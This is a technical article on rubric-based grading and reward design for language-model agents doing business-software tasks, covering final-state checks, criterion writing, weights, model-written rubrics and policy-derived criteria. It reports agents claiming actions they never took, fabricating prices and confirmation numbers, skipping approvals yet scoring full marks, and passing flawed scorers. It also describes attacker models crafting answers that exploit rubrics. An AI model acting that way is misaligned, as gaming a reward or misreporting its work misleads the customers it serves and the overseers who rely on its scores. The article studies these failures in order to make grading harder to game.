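# Rubric grading for business software tasks whose final state cannot settle success

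## Why the final state of a business task does not settle whether it was done well

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools, for example to look up a customer, change a record, edit a spreadsheet or send an email. Companies try such agents on office work, and developers have to grade the results to compare agents and train better ones. A short program can do part of the grading, such as checking the database afterwards to confirm that a support ticket is in the right queue. Other questions, such as whether the agent followed company policy or explained a bill correctly, require someone to read what happened and make a judgment.

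In rubric grading, a second language model, called the judge, answers those other questions. For each task, the designers write a rubric, which is a list of statements (criteria) in ordinary language, and the judge marks each one as met or unmet. Criteria often carry weights because some matter more than others. The verifier consists of the programs, the judge and the rule that combines their verdicts into one score.

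### How a score trains an agent

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to train a model. It starts with a task, which consists of a request, a set of records in a known state, and tools for working on them. The agent attempts the task several times, and each complete attempt, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called a rollout. The verifier gives each rollout a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the steps in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable, and the process repeats with the updated model. For example, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each question, scored them, and updated the model with GRPO, an algorithm that rates each attempt against the other attempts at the same task.

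Agents are usually rewarded only at the end of a task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a sandbox for business tasks in which every intermediate step earns zero and the finished rollout earns one if all the task's checks pass. That single number doesn't show which steps deserved the credit. The training update reinforces whatever the successful rollouts contained, including a skipped approval if no check covers approvals. A gap in the checks that would only inflate an agent's score on a leaderboard can therefore make the mistake habitual when the same checks supply the reward.

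### What an end-state check can settle

An executable check is a program that returns pass or fail. An end-state check is an executable check that examines only the final state, meaning the contents of the databases, files and mailboxes when the agent stops. The most common form compares the whole database with a reference copy, as in *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024). *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) defines a task as solved if the agent ends in a state equivalent to a target state, which designers produce by running a sequence of tool calls known to be correct.

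Grading the final state suits tasks with one correct result. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to find the head of the design department, locate that person's primary email account and switch on an out-of-office message whose wording the requester supplies. The correct result is a single change to one account, and the order in which the agent looks people up doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison is cheap to run, gives the same result every time, and detects side effects such as a second account with the message switched on. Li and colleagues grade all 507 of their tasks on the final state, and only 30 of those tasks also have rubric criteria.

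Grading the agent's reply instead of the final state would miss some failures. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a Salesforce benchmark of customer-relations work, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) report a rollout in which a $15.50 checkout should have left the customer with 155 loyalty points. The agent ran the whole checkout twice and left 310. Its reply, the required calls and their order all passed, and only the check on the loyalty balance failed. For four systems they examined this way, grading the reply alone gave a success rate 10.5 to 11 percentage points above the rate of strict passes, which are rollouts that meet everything declared for the task. So the grading has to include the final state, even though that state leaves out some of what determines whether the task was done well.

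### What the final state leaves open

Designers have to work to give a task a single correct result. Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for each simulated customer, ran trial conversations, and rewrote the instructions until only one database outcome was possible. Leaving out a customer's payment preference could be enough to allow more than one. Ordinary office requests are not prepared this way. A manager who wants a complaint "sorted out" may be equally happy with a credit on the next invoice or a refund to the card.

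Thinkingbox keeps some of this vagueness. The opening request omits facts that the simulated user gives only if the agent asks. The task file contains those facts, so the checks still have a fixed target. A preference that the requester has never put into words, such as how much detail a summary should have, is harder to check because no reference database contains it.

When a task has several acceptable results and the checker allows for only one, good work fails. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 57 failing verdicts from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks graded largely on final state, and judged that 8 of them (14%) had rejected valid solutions. The sample is small, and the rate seems to depend a good deal on how narrow the tasks are. *Veritas* (2026) tested verifiers on equivalent and corrupted end states, and found no task in τ²-bench, the successor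 to τ-bench, that rejected an equivalent result. Careful task writing can evidently keep this error rare, but it does so by leaving out open-ended requests.

The opposite error, full marks for bad work, looks more serious in business settings, because there the permission for an act matters as much as its result. Yao and colleagues conceded the point when they introduced their benchmark: an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still match the target database. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, set out to measure how often something like this happens. They took rollouts of three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 judge each one on six further points:

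- whether the agent's actions obeyed policy;
- whether its statements about policy were true;
- whether its claims matched the calls it had made;
- whether it reported data accurately;
- whether it respected the user's stated wishes;
- whether it answered the user's questions.

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes, depending on model and domain, failed at least one of the extra conditions. These conditions also changed the ranking in the retail tasks. Mistral-Large-3 had scored 68% to Kimi-K2-Thinking's 61%, but with the conditions applied it scored 16% to Kimi-K2-Thinking's 27%.

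The researchers read all 131 cases in the airline tasks where the judge had reported a violation, and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them. However, GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, and it scored best. A more important limitation is that any single violation disqualifies a rollout, so misquoting a fee rule counts as much as issuing an unauthorised refund. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest grading violations by risk.

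A case in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) shows how mild a procedural violation can be. A customer with seven flight reservations asked an agent to find the clashes and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it a perfect reward. AgentPex, the researchers' tool for extracting rules from an agent's instructions and testing rollouts against them, gave it 85 out of 100. The agent had made a few chatty remarks, had written to the customer in the same message as a tool call four times, and had not looked the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations. Skipping that check departed from a plan that AgentPex itself had generated. Few airlines would call this a failed job. The final state does miss many procedural faults, but counting them does not measure harm, so somebody has to decide which ones matter.

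Like permission, the order of steps can't always be checked from the final state. A credit posted on Monday and approved on Tuesday leaves the same account balance as one approved before posting. An attempt at a forbidden action leaves the records unchanged if the tool blocks it, but Banerjee and colleagues still count the attempt as a violation.

A database comparison also reveals little about what an agent told the customer. An agent can disclose one customer's invoice to another in a chat without changing any account. According to the GPT-5 judge, Mistral-Large-3 reported data faithfully in only 45% of its airline rollouts, and its errors included made-up prices and confirmation numbers. The comparison is least informative when the agent should change nothing, for example because policy forbids what the customer wants. *Veritas* found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench in which the reference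 solution makes no change to the database. An agent that does nothing passes the comparison on all 24 and gets full marks on the 23 that have no other check. If these scores were used as training rewards, silence would earn as much as a clear and correct refusal on those 23 tasks.

The value of some work lies inside a document. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied investment-banking tasks that take a banker five hours on average and end in workbooks, slide decks and reports. An end-state check can confirm that the workbook exists and that a given cell contains a formula and shows the right figure. These checks do not establish whether the financial model as a whole recalculates sensibly when an assumption changes, whether the charts agree with the data behind them, or whether the stated case for an acquisition fits the analysis.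 The experts in that study needed between 67 and 128 separate criteria per task to assess such questions.

### From exact answers to rubrics as rewards

Training on automatic scores first succeeded in fields where answers are easy to check. In mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They later applied the same idea to customer service, where a program compares the final state of the database with a target state.

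Rubrics came in from evaluation. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, scored models against criteria that physicians had written, and Gunjal and colleagues took the step of using criteria like these as the training reward itself. Each question in their medical and science datasets had its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, which a language model wrote with a reference answer in front of it. In the plainest version of the method the judge rules on every item separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

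r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. An exact-answer reward is the special case with one criterion of weight 1, where a comparison with the known answer replaces the judge. The formula thus puts exact checks and judgements on one scale. It also lets meeting one criterion make up for failing another, which is tolerable when grading a medical explanation but much less so when the failure is an unapproved payment.

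Those experiments involved written answers, with no tools and no records to damage. A survey of the work that followed, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), concludes that rubric rewards complement verifiable ones rather than merely replacing them. It bases this partly on a result in which training with verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions did better than training with either alone. Business tasks, by contrast, need both kinds of grading on the same rollout. Dücker and colleagues say agent benchmarks have recently moved in this direction, from "verifiable" domains to what they call "semi-verifiable" ones, where a verifier decides whether criteria are met by examining files and changes to the environment.

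### Four sources of evidence, and a billing complaint

If the final state is not enough, a verifier needs other material to work from. Banerjee and colleagues preserve the visible dialogue, the tool calls, the final state and a log of how their system routed each request. Their tasks end in records and replies. For office work in general, where much of the product is a document, four sources cover most of what a grader could want:

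- **Final state.** It establishes what changed and what did not, whatever route the agent took.
- **Action log.** This is the ordered record of tool calls, with their arguments and results. It establishes sequence, and it includes attempts that failed.
- **Deliverables.** These are the files or emails that the task required the agent to produce, kept in their original form.
- **Messages.** These are what the agent told people in the course of the work.

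Often a grader has to compare the agent's messages with the log to find the evidence. Cao and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 repeatedly committed to an action once the user had confirmed it, then never made the call. The message reads well on its own, and the log shows only that no call was made, so the grader needs both to see that GPT-5 didn't do what it said it would.

In a made-up task, a customer complains about a bill, and the agent must resolve the complaint, update the account, and email the account manager a summary. The task's designers define four executable checks and five criteria.

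| Requirement | Type | Weight | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint is in the right queue | Executable check | – | Final state |
| Complaint has the right priority | Executable check | – | Final state |
| Renewal date is unchanged | Executable check | – | Final state, against the starting records |
| One summary went to the account manager | Executable check | – | Final state of the mailbox |
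| Credit had approval before posting | Criterion, mandatory | 3 | Action log, messages |
| Disputed amount is explained correctly | Criterion | 2 | Messages and summary, against the billing records |
| No other customer's data is disclosed | Criterion | 2 | Messages and summary |
| Pending work is described as pending | Criterion | 2 | Messages and summary, against the action log |
| Summary has a usable layout | Criterion | 1 | Summary email |

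The renewal date is an example of protected state, meaning records that the task gave the agent no authority to change. "Mandatory" means that failing the criterion sets the whole reward to zero, regardless of the other results. How to combine the remaining verdicts into one number is a separate choice. The summary email is listed under two sources because a program can count the messages in the outbox, but the judge has to read the email itself.

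Whether approval can be tested with a check or needs a criterion also depends on how it is recorded. A program can verify approval given through a button in the billing system by comparing the approval's timestamp with the credit's, without a judge. But if a supervisor writes "fine, go ahead" in a chat thread, someone has to read the thread and decide whether those words covered this credit.

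## Writing criteria that capture what the user asked for

A vague criterion makes the judge's verdict unreliable. If a criterion in the billing task reads "the agent handled the complaint well", two careful readers may disagree about the same rollout, and training will reinforce whatever the judge happens to prefer. So before any agent attempts the task, someone who knows the work has to turn the request into statements that are clearly true or false of a finished rollout.

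### From a request to testable statements

In the billing task, suppose a team leader writes to the agent: "Harbour Dental says its September bill is $236.40 too high. Please sort it out, update the account and let Dana know where things stand." Dana is the account manager. The billing records show that $180.00 of the disputed amount is a support charge that a clerk entered twice. The other $56.40 is for extra usage, which the customer owes.

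An expert starts with what the note explicitly asks for: a resolution, an updated account and a message to Dana. The expert then adds the requirements that nobody wrote down because any competent colleague would assume them. For example, the reply shouldn't quote another customer's invoice, and the summary shouldn't describe a credit as posted while it is still waiting for approval. Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data, calls these implicit constraints. In its example, a restaurant rota shouldn't assign staff who observe religious dietary rules to prepare pork, even if nobody says so. Other unstated requirements come from company policy, which the expert can look up.

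One criterion in the billing rubric says that the disputed amount "is explained correctly". That wording leaves the judge to work out the right explanation from the billing records, and the judge may get it wrong. A guide for tax specialists who write rubrics, *best practices*, tells them to avoid the words "correctly" and "incorrectly" altogether. A repaired version contains the answer:

> The reply to the customer attributes $180.00 of the disputed $236.40 to a duplicate support charge, and the other $56.40 to extra usage that is still payable.

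*QUBRIC* (2026), a method for designing questions and rubrics together, calls a criterion "constitutive" if a judge can apply it using only the criterion and the response. The method treats this as a matter of degree, which seems right for agents. No matter how a criterion is worded, the judge still has to read the action log to find out whether a supervisor approved a credit.

The expert also has to decide how close a figure must be. The tax guide suggests a tolerance of 0.5% to 1% for calculated numbers. On the $180.00 credit, a 1% tolerance would accept $178.20, leaving the customer $1.80 short. Figures copied from a record should match to the cent, while the criterion for a forecast of next quarter's usage charge should allow for rounding and reasonable differences in method.

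A criterion can be precise and still test the wrong thing. *KWBench (2026)*, a benchmark of professional work in which the model has to notice the problem unprompted, addresses this with a rule that criteria should test action rather than acknowledgment. An agent could satisfy "the summary mentions that the credit needs approval" without seeking approval, whereas "the agent sends the $180.00 credit to a supervisor for approval" tests whether it acted. Another of the benchmark's rules is that a rubric shouldn't require a calculation that a real practitioner wouldn't do.

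### How finely to split a criterion

Most advice on rubrics includes some form of "one claim per criterion". If a single criterion covers both the explanation and the tone of a reply, a failing verdict doesn't show which was at fault. Yet the repaired criterion above joins two amounts with "and". An expert who took the rule literally might split it into four: the reply mentions $180.00, mentions a duplicate charge, mentions $56.40, and mentions extra usage. A reply that swapped the two amounts would still meet all four.

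In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) recommend "maximum viable atomicity", which means splitting a criterion into the smallest parts that are still meaningful, and no further. PaperNotes' online summary of an early version of the paper gives a musical example. A C7 chord consists of C, E, G and B flat. If the rubric grades each note separately, an answer with B natural instead of B flat earns 75%, although it names a different chord. Training on that reward would push a model towards answers that are confident and almost correct, but still wrong.

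The rubric-writing instructions in *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, require the writer to merge two criteria if one observable mistake would make both fail, since such criteria measure the same thing. Without a rule like this, the weight of an error depends on how many times the writer describes it. Swapping the two amounts in the reply is one mistake, so a single criterion should cover both amounts. Disclosing another customer's invoice needs its own criterion, because an agent could do that while explaining the bill perfectly.

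Rubric length also limits how specific criteria can be. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, avoids writing a separate criterion for each fact because complex tasks would then need rubrics of more than 1,000 items. Its rubrics have between 38 and 49 criteria, with a median of 43. The paper gives a formula of about ten criteria per level of difficulty, but level 2 tasks have 38 criteria instead of the expected 20, so the formula seems to be a loose guide at best.

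### Weights, mandatory criteria and conditions

Rubric writers use different scales for weights. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole number from −10 to 10. The negative weights allow criteria that describe harmful answers to lower the score. *QUBRIC* has only two weights, 3 for core content and 1 for extras. The finer scale can show smaller differences in importance, but few experts could explain why a criterion deserves a 6 rather than a 7.

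*PRBench* also had an independent expert review each finished rubric and mark every criterion "agree" or "disagree", with 93.9% agreement. This is good evidence that the criteria were clear and sensible, but weaker evidence that the rubrics were complete, because a reviewer checking a list can easily overlook what isn't on it.

Some criteria should be mandatory, because failing a weighted criterion only lowers the score. Approval of the credit carries 3 of the 10 points in the billing rubric, so as an ordinary criterion it would let an agent post an unapproved credit and still score 0.7. *KWBench* makes a criterion mandatory if it captures the insight that separates a correct answer from an incorrect one. For office work, a similar test is whether a manager would reject otherwise perfect work over that one fault, as they would for an unapproved credit but not for a clumsy layout.

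Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. Surge AI gives the example of a rule that refunds customers automatically if their balance is below a threshold, unless their fraud score is too high. A criterion about the fraud score has nothing to test when the balance is above the threshold. Similarly, the billing rubric gives 2 points for "pending work is described as pending", which applies only if some work is pending. Suppose a rollout leaves nothing pending and its only fault is a wrong explanation, which loses 2 points. It scores 8/10 (0.80) if the inapplicable criterion counts as met and 6/10 (0.60) if it counts as unmet. Leaving the criterion out of both the points earned and the points available gives 6/8 (0.75), which is the fairest score because the agent neither gains nor loses from a criterion that didn't apply.

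A conditional criterion is risky when the agent controls whether the condition is met. If the most important criterion in a rubric is that any credit the agent posts must have approval, an agent that never posts a credit can't fail it. The expert has to add a separate criterion requiring the agent to submit the credit.

### The ComplexConstraints principles

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI present a dataset with the same name as their paper. It has a public benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria, and a separate training set of 1,000 prompts, most of them for business writing, scheduling and similar work. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria. One expert drafts the prompt and a reference response, the rubric is based on both, and a second expert reviews the result.

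The workshop version, *Complex-IF and Beyond* (2026), announces five design principles, and PaperNotes lists them. Maximum viable atomicity is the first.

Criteria should reflect the user's intent rather than the literal wording of the request. Before drafting any criteria, rubric writers read several model responses and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. Surge AI gives the example of a user who asks for the last three characters of each filename in order to get the file extensions. A literal rubric would reward code that fails on ".jpeg" and ".c", and would penalise code that splits the name at the final dot.

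Third, the writer sorts criteria into requirements, extras and pitfalls. The reward treats them differently:

r = (share of requirements met) + α × (share of extras met) − β × (share of pitfalls hit)

The constants α and β set how much extras and pitfalls count. Including an extra can raise an agent's score and hitting a pitfall can lower it, but omitting an extra or avoiding a pitfall has no effect. In the billing task, a tip on avoiding usage charges would be an extra, and promising an unconfirmed refund date would be a pitfall.

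The fourth principle is to calibrate each criterion against the judge. The criterion's writer grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In the billing task, the writer might change $180.00 to $108.00 in a good reply. This process revealed that the judge had counted "his heart" as alliteration when applying a criterion that asked a poem to "avoid alliteration". The fix was to define alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

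The fifth principle is that criteria for agent tasks should follow a professional workflow and cover completeness, correctness and compliance with constraints. The revised paper has four principles instead of five. It drops the fifth, keeps the sorting of criteria only as part of the reward formula, and adds a principle about difficulty, because a model learns most from tasks that it sometimes passes.

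The principles are sensible, but there is little evidence for each one separately. In the training run on ComplexConstraints, every criterion was a requirement and both constants were zero, so the run didn't test the three-way sorting. Mehta and colleagues say that which design decisions produce the gains is still an open question.

### Do expert rubrics measure quality better than programs?

Mehta and colleagues mainly criticize IFEval, a widely used benchmark whose 25 types of constraint, such as word counts and forbidden characters, are simple enough for a program to check. A model can write nonsense and still pass if it avoids commas or the letter "c". They argue that expert rubrics are valid in three ways: they cover more of what matters, predict performance elsewhere, and separate strong models from weak ones.

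The point about coverage is convincing, but IFEval is a weak example of programmatic checking. A program that compares a customer's account with a target state checks something the business cares about, and it will be more reliable than any judge at confirming that a renewal date hasn't changed. The argument shows that programs leave out important things, but it gives no reason to prefer a rubric where both methods apply.

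The evidence on prediction comes from training. A model trained on the rubrics improved on other benchmarks, including AdvancedIF. The paper describes AdvancedIF as independently developed, but Surge AI says in a post that it helped Meta build the benchmark. A second model improved on τ²-bench after rubric training in Surge's simulated company, which is better evidence because τ²-bench has its own grading. But a rubric can be useful for training without being an accurate measure. The paper doesn't report a direct test of accuracy, in which experts would rate whole responses without seeing the rubric, and their ratings would be compared with both the rubric scores and the programs' scores.

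In a June 2026 leaderboard snapshot, Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts, and two models did so on none. Mehta and colleagues call this separation between models discriminant validity, but in psychometrics that term usually means that a test doesn't track qualities it isn't supposed to measure, which a wide spread of scores can't show. Requiring a response to meet every criterion also magnifies the judge's errors. With about 20 criteria per prompt, a judge that wrongly failed one criterion in 50, independently each time, would pass only about 67% of perfect responses.

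Surge has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Sacra's *Human Rubrics Boost RL 13%*, a page of investor research, describes the company's business as turning expert judgment into a reusable reward function. That doesn't make the claim false, but it makes the choice of IFEval as the comparison and the missing test against expert ratings more serious concerns.

### Requests with more than one reading

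Restating the user's intent works when the context points to one reading, as it does with the file extensions, but less well when a thoughtful colleague would still be unsure. The ComplexConstraints prompts are all single-turn, so a model that asked a question would get no answer, and the rubric's author has to choose a reading in advance. Agents in business software, by contrast, can usually ask someone what the user meant.

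Suppose Harbour Dental writes, "Please cancel the support charge." This could mean removing a duplicate charge or ending the support plan. The records don't show which the customer meant, and a wrong guess might leave a dental practice without support. The rubric should require the agent to ask, and should name the fact at issue: "Before ending the support plan, the agent asks whether the customer wants to end the plan or only remove the duplicate charge." If the criterion said only that the agent "asks a clarifying question", "Is there anything else I should know?" would satisfy it.

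Other ambiguities don't need a question. If nobody has said whether the $180.00 should come back as a credit or a card refund, the criterion and any executable check should accept either. If the account has a note that the customer always wants credits, only the credit is right, and asking wastes the customer's time. A penalty for asking about things already settled in the records helps, because an agent that earns points for questions will otherwise learn to ask them every time.

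In many test environments, a second language model plays the customer from a script and, as in Thinkingbox, may reveal some facts only when asked. A rubric can fairly hold the agent responsible only for what the agent knew or could have found out. If the simulated user states a preference in its first message, the rubric should no longer require the agent to ask about it. If the agent asks and the answer contradicts the script, the agent shouldn't lose points for acting on that answer.

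Instructions can also change during a task. A customer might accept a credit, then ask for a card refund instead after the agent has posted the credit. A check against the original target state would fail the agent for doing what the customer wanted. The fair approach is to judge each action by the instruction in force when the agent took it. Posting the credit was right at the time, and the later request requires the agent to reverse the credit before issuing the refund, so that the customer doesn't get the money twice.

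These differences between conversations matter more in training than in evaluation. Under GRPO, a rollout may look better than others in its group only because its simulated user was unusually forthcoming. Conversation also makes tasks harder. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Laban and colleagues in which models' performance fell by 39% on average when single-turn tasks became underspecified conversations. Separate criteria for finding out the customer's preference and for acting on it would show where an agent went wrong.

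### Rubrics that models write

Expert rubrics are slow to produce. *FinProBench* reports about four hours per task, or about 35 minutes when a task inherits 60% to 70% of its criteria from a rubric for the whole professional role. Having a language model write the criteria takes far less time. *QUBRIC* first extracts the explicit constraints from the question, then compares a stronger model's response with a weaker one's and draws criteria from what the better response contains and the worse one lacks. The method suits requirements that at least one of the models can meet. If both responses disclosed another customer's invoice, the comparison would not show that this was wrong.

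The best-known comparison of human-written and model-written rubrics is a benchmark called RubricBench. According to Mehta and colleagues, it kept the judge fixed and varied only the source of the rubric, and accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics. Producing more model-written rubrics brought diminishing returns. Two studies from 2026 look more closely at what is wrong with the generated criteria, which an average gap doesn't show.

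*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks in which the honest answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Each task has a small, closed set of documents and a question that calls for a conclusion they can't support, for example because its premise is false or because credible sources conflict. Each task also has a certificate that lists what an honest answer must include and must not claim. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. An attacker (Claude Opus 5) then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well, honest or not. A judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric, and Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The attack succeeds if the answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

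In one task, the question required a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no prevention trials. The rubric that Claude Sonnet wrote treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero and gave "0.0%" full credit on that criterion. The attacker's answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which said the documents supported no estimate, scored 36. The same defect could easily occur in the billing task. If the customer asks when the credit will arrive and the records contain no date, the criterion "the reply states the arrival date" rewards the agent for making one up.

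Across 150 tasks, the attacks succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other nine models in between. On 45 harder tasks the range was 36% to 98%, but the researchers had chosen these tasks because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them. Seven of the 11 models did worse on the harder tasks than a generic rule that favours decisive answers, which the attacker beat 64% of the time. Explicit warnings in the prompt did not solve the problem. Rubrics that followed the certificates withstood every attack on the 45 tasks. This shows that a safe rubric is possible, although these rubrics had an advantage because the final check used the same certificates.

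The exact rates are much less certain than the defect's existence. Qin and colleagues changed only the final checker, keeping one model's 45 rubrics, the attacks and the judge's scores the same, and the success rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7% depending on the checker. Opus 5, the best rubric writer in the comparison, was also the attacker and the checker.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to repair generated rubrics before training starts. They distinguish missing criteria from criteria that are too loosely worded. For instance, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the capital of France gives full marks to one that names Paris but places it in Asia. Their system, RubricArmor, has a language model write a response that meets every criterion but contains a defect. If a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious, a repair model rewrites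 the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if several in a row produce no accepted revision.

The researchers measured how often a rubric gave the better of two responses the higher score, counting ties as half, so chance would give 50%. Over nine sets of comparisons, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question averaged 70.1%, the best rival method averaged 74.0%, and RubricArmor averaged 77.1%. The repairs therefore removed a little under a quarter of the errors from direct generation, though some of the remaining errors may come from the judge rather than the rubrics. In one set of comparisons, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

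Writing out an actual bad response was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric. The better rubrics also helped in training, where RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures across three small models and 2,000 chat queries. The margin varied a good deal. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor and to 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics. Qwen3-4B rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with RubricArmor and to 41.7% with unrepaired rubrics.

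These were chat responses, each graded on only a handful of criteria, with no company records to change. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can carry over into the revised rubric. More fundamentally, the attacker can exploit only defects that some model in the loop recognises as defects. If Harbour Dental's contract requires Dana to approve every credit personally, and neither the request nor the documents mention it, seven rounds of attack and repair will not produce that criterion, so someone who knows the account has to supply it.

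## Deriving criteria from operating procedures and policy documents

Some rules are known only to people who know the account, but companies write many others down. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a company's written instructions for a recurring task, and policy documents set out what staff may and may not do. Both apply whether or not a request mentions them, and both can be very long. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents 65 office tasks, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, but the median request is 53 words long. The rubrics contain 824 criteria, all written as programs. About 72% of them require an outcome, and the other 28% forbid one, such as a termination ticket that nobody had authority to file. The best of 30 model configurations met every criterion in 36.2% of its attempts.

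Turning such a document into a rubric takes five steps: split it into clauses, classify each clause, record when it applies and what would show compliance, select the clauses that a task triggers, and write each selected clause as a check or a criterion. Suppose the handbook for the billing task includes these made-up sections:

> 1.4 "Supervisor" means a team leader or manager in the billing department.
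>
> 4.2 Staff may correct billing errors with a credit or a refund. They must get a supervisor's approval before posting a credit or refund above $150, unless it reverses a charge the billing system has flagged as a duplicate.
>
> 4.3 Staff must not split a credit to keep it below the approval limit.
>
> 7.5 Staff must correct a confirmed billing error on the day the customer reports it.

### Splitting and classifying the clauses

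Section 4.2 contains a permission (staff may use a credit or a refund) and an obligation (they must get approval above $150). These should become separate clauses, but the exception has to stay with the obligation it limits. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, splits compound clauses until each has one condition and one remedy.

Splitting can also separate a clause from text it depends on. Without section 1.4, a judge might accept an approval from Dana, who is an account manager, not a supervisor in the billing department. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) converts procedure manuals into tests for agents. It divides a manual along its headings, then uses a language model to link passages that refer to each other, explicitly or implicitly.

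A clause's type determines what it can contribute to a rubric. An obligation becomes a requirement that the agent did something, and a prohibition becomes a requirement that it did not. A permission adds no requirement, but the rubric shouldn't penalise what it allows. For example, under section 4.2, an agent shouldn't lose points for choosing a refund over a credit unless the customer has asked for one of them. A definition, such as section 1.4, fixes the meaning of words in other clauses.

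Real procedures often blur these types, for instance by using "should" for both duties and advice. Internet standards avoid this by following RFC 2119, which assigns fixed meanings to "must", "should" and "may". *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested procedures rewritten in this style on SOP-Bench, a benchmark from Amazon. The rewriting raised the success rate of the model DeepSeek V3.2 from 60.8% to 82.6%. However, in some trials the model had inferred the answer from the clearer text without calling the tools. Among trials with a coverage score of at least 0.5, the threshold for having followed the procedure, the success rate was 78.4%. Clearer wording therefore seems to help agents follow a procedure, but grading only the answer will overstate the improvement.

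### Recording triggers, exceptions and evidence

For each obligation and prohibition, the writer records what triggers it, what lifts it and what evidence would show compliance. The record for the approval clause might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Section 4.2, second sentence; version in force on the day of the task |
| Type | Obligation |
| Trigger | The agent posts a credit or refund of $150.01 or more |
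| Exception | The billing system has flagged the original charge as a duplicate |
| Requirement | A supervisor, as defined in section 1.4, approves this credit before the agent posts it |
| Evidence | The approval, the posting in the action log, and the duplicate flag in the billing records |

The trigger gives an exact amount because staff may disagree about where a limit falls. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether a rule requiring a manager's approval for expenses above $250 covers an expense of exactly $250. Read strictly, it doesn't, but a finance team may have applied it to $250 expenses for years. The person responsible for the policy should settle this before anyone grades a $250 expense.

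The evidence must show whether the agent performed the duty itself. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,811 tasks in 10 industrial domains, built around synthetic procedures. The similarly named *SOPBench* (2025) is a separate benchmark that uses programs to check whether agents follow routines and constraints. The two agent designs tested in *SOP-Bench* had average success rates of 27% and 48%, though models have improved a great deal since. *MENTOR* (2026) identifies a flaw in the *SOP-Bench* patient-intake tasks. The simulated registration tool returns the correct stored record whatever details the agent enters. The scorer checks only the tool's output, so agents often ignored what they had just looked up, entered the wrong details and still passed. The same thing could happen in the billing task if a grader accepted any approval in the log, including one for another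 customer's credit.

The writer also has to decide what happens when evidence is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into rules that allow or block an agent's tool calls. A precondition blocks a call until the required fact is on record. A prohibition blocks it only if a disqualifying fact is on record, so an empty record lets the call through. For this reason, the compiler defaults to preconditions for approvals. Similarly, the rubric criterion "the log shows a supervisor's approval" is safer than "nothing shows that approval was refused", but it is fair only if the test environment records approvals reliably.

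### Selecting the clauses and settling a conflict

The writer compares the task's facts with each record. The $180.00 credit is above the limit, so the approval clause applies. The support charge is a duplicate, but the exception doesn't apply because a clerk entered the charge twice and the billing system never flagged it. The case is a useful test because an agent could understandably make the mistake of skipping approval for a duplicate. Section 4.3 also applies, since an agent could post two credits of $90.00 to keep each one below the limit.

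Section 7.5 also applies, because the customer reported an error and the records confirm it. This section gives the agent a reason to act, which the approval clause alone does not.

If the only supervisor is away until tomorrow, section 7.5 still requires a correction today, but section 4.2 forbids the agent to post it. Checking each clause separately won't reveal this conflict. Yu, Kim and Choi acknowledge a similar limit in their compiler, where two rules can each pass inspection and still block each other.

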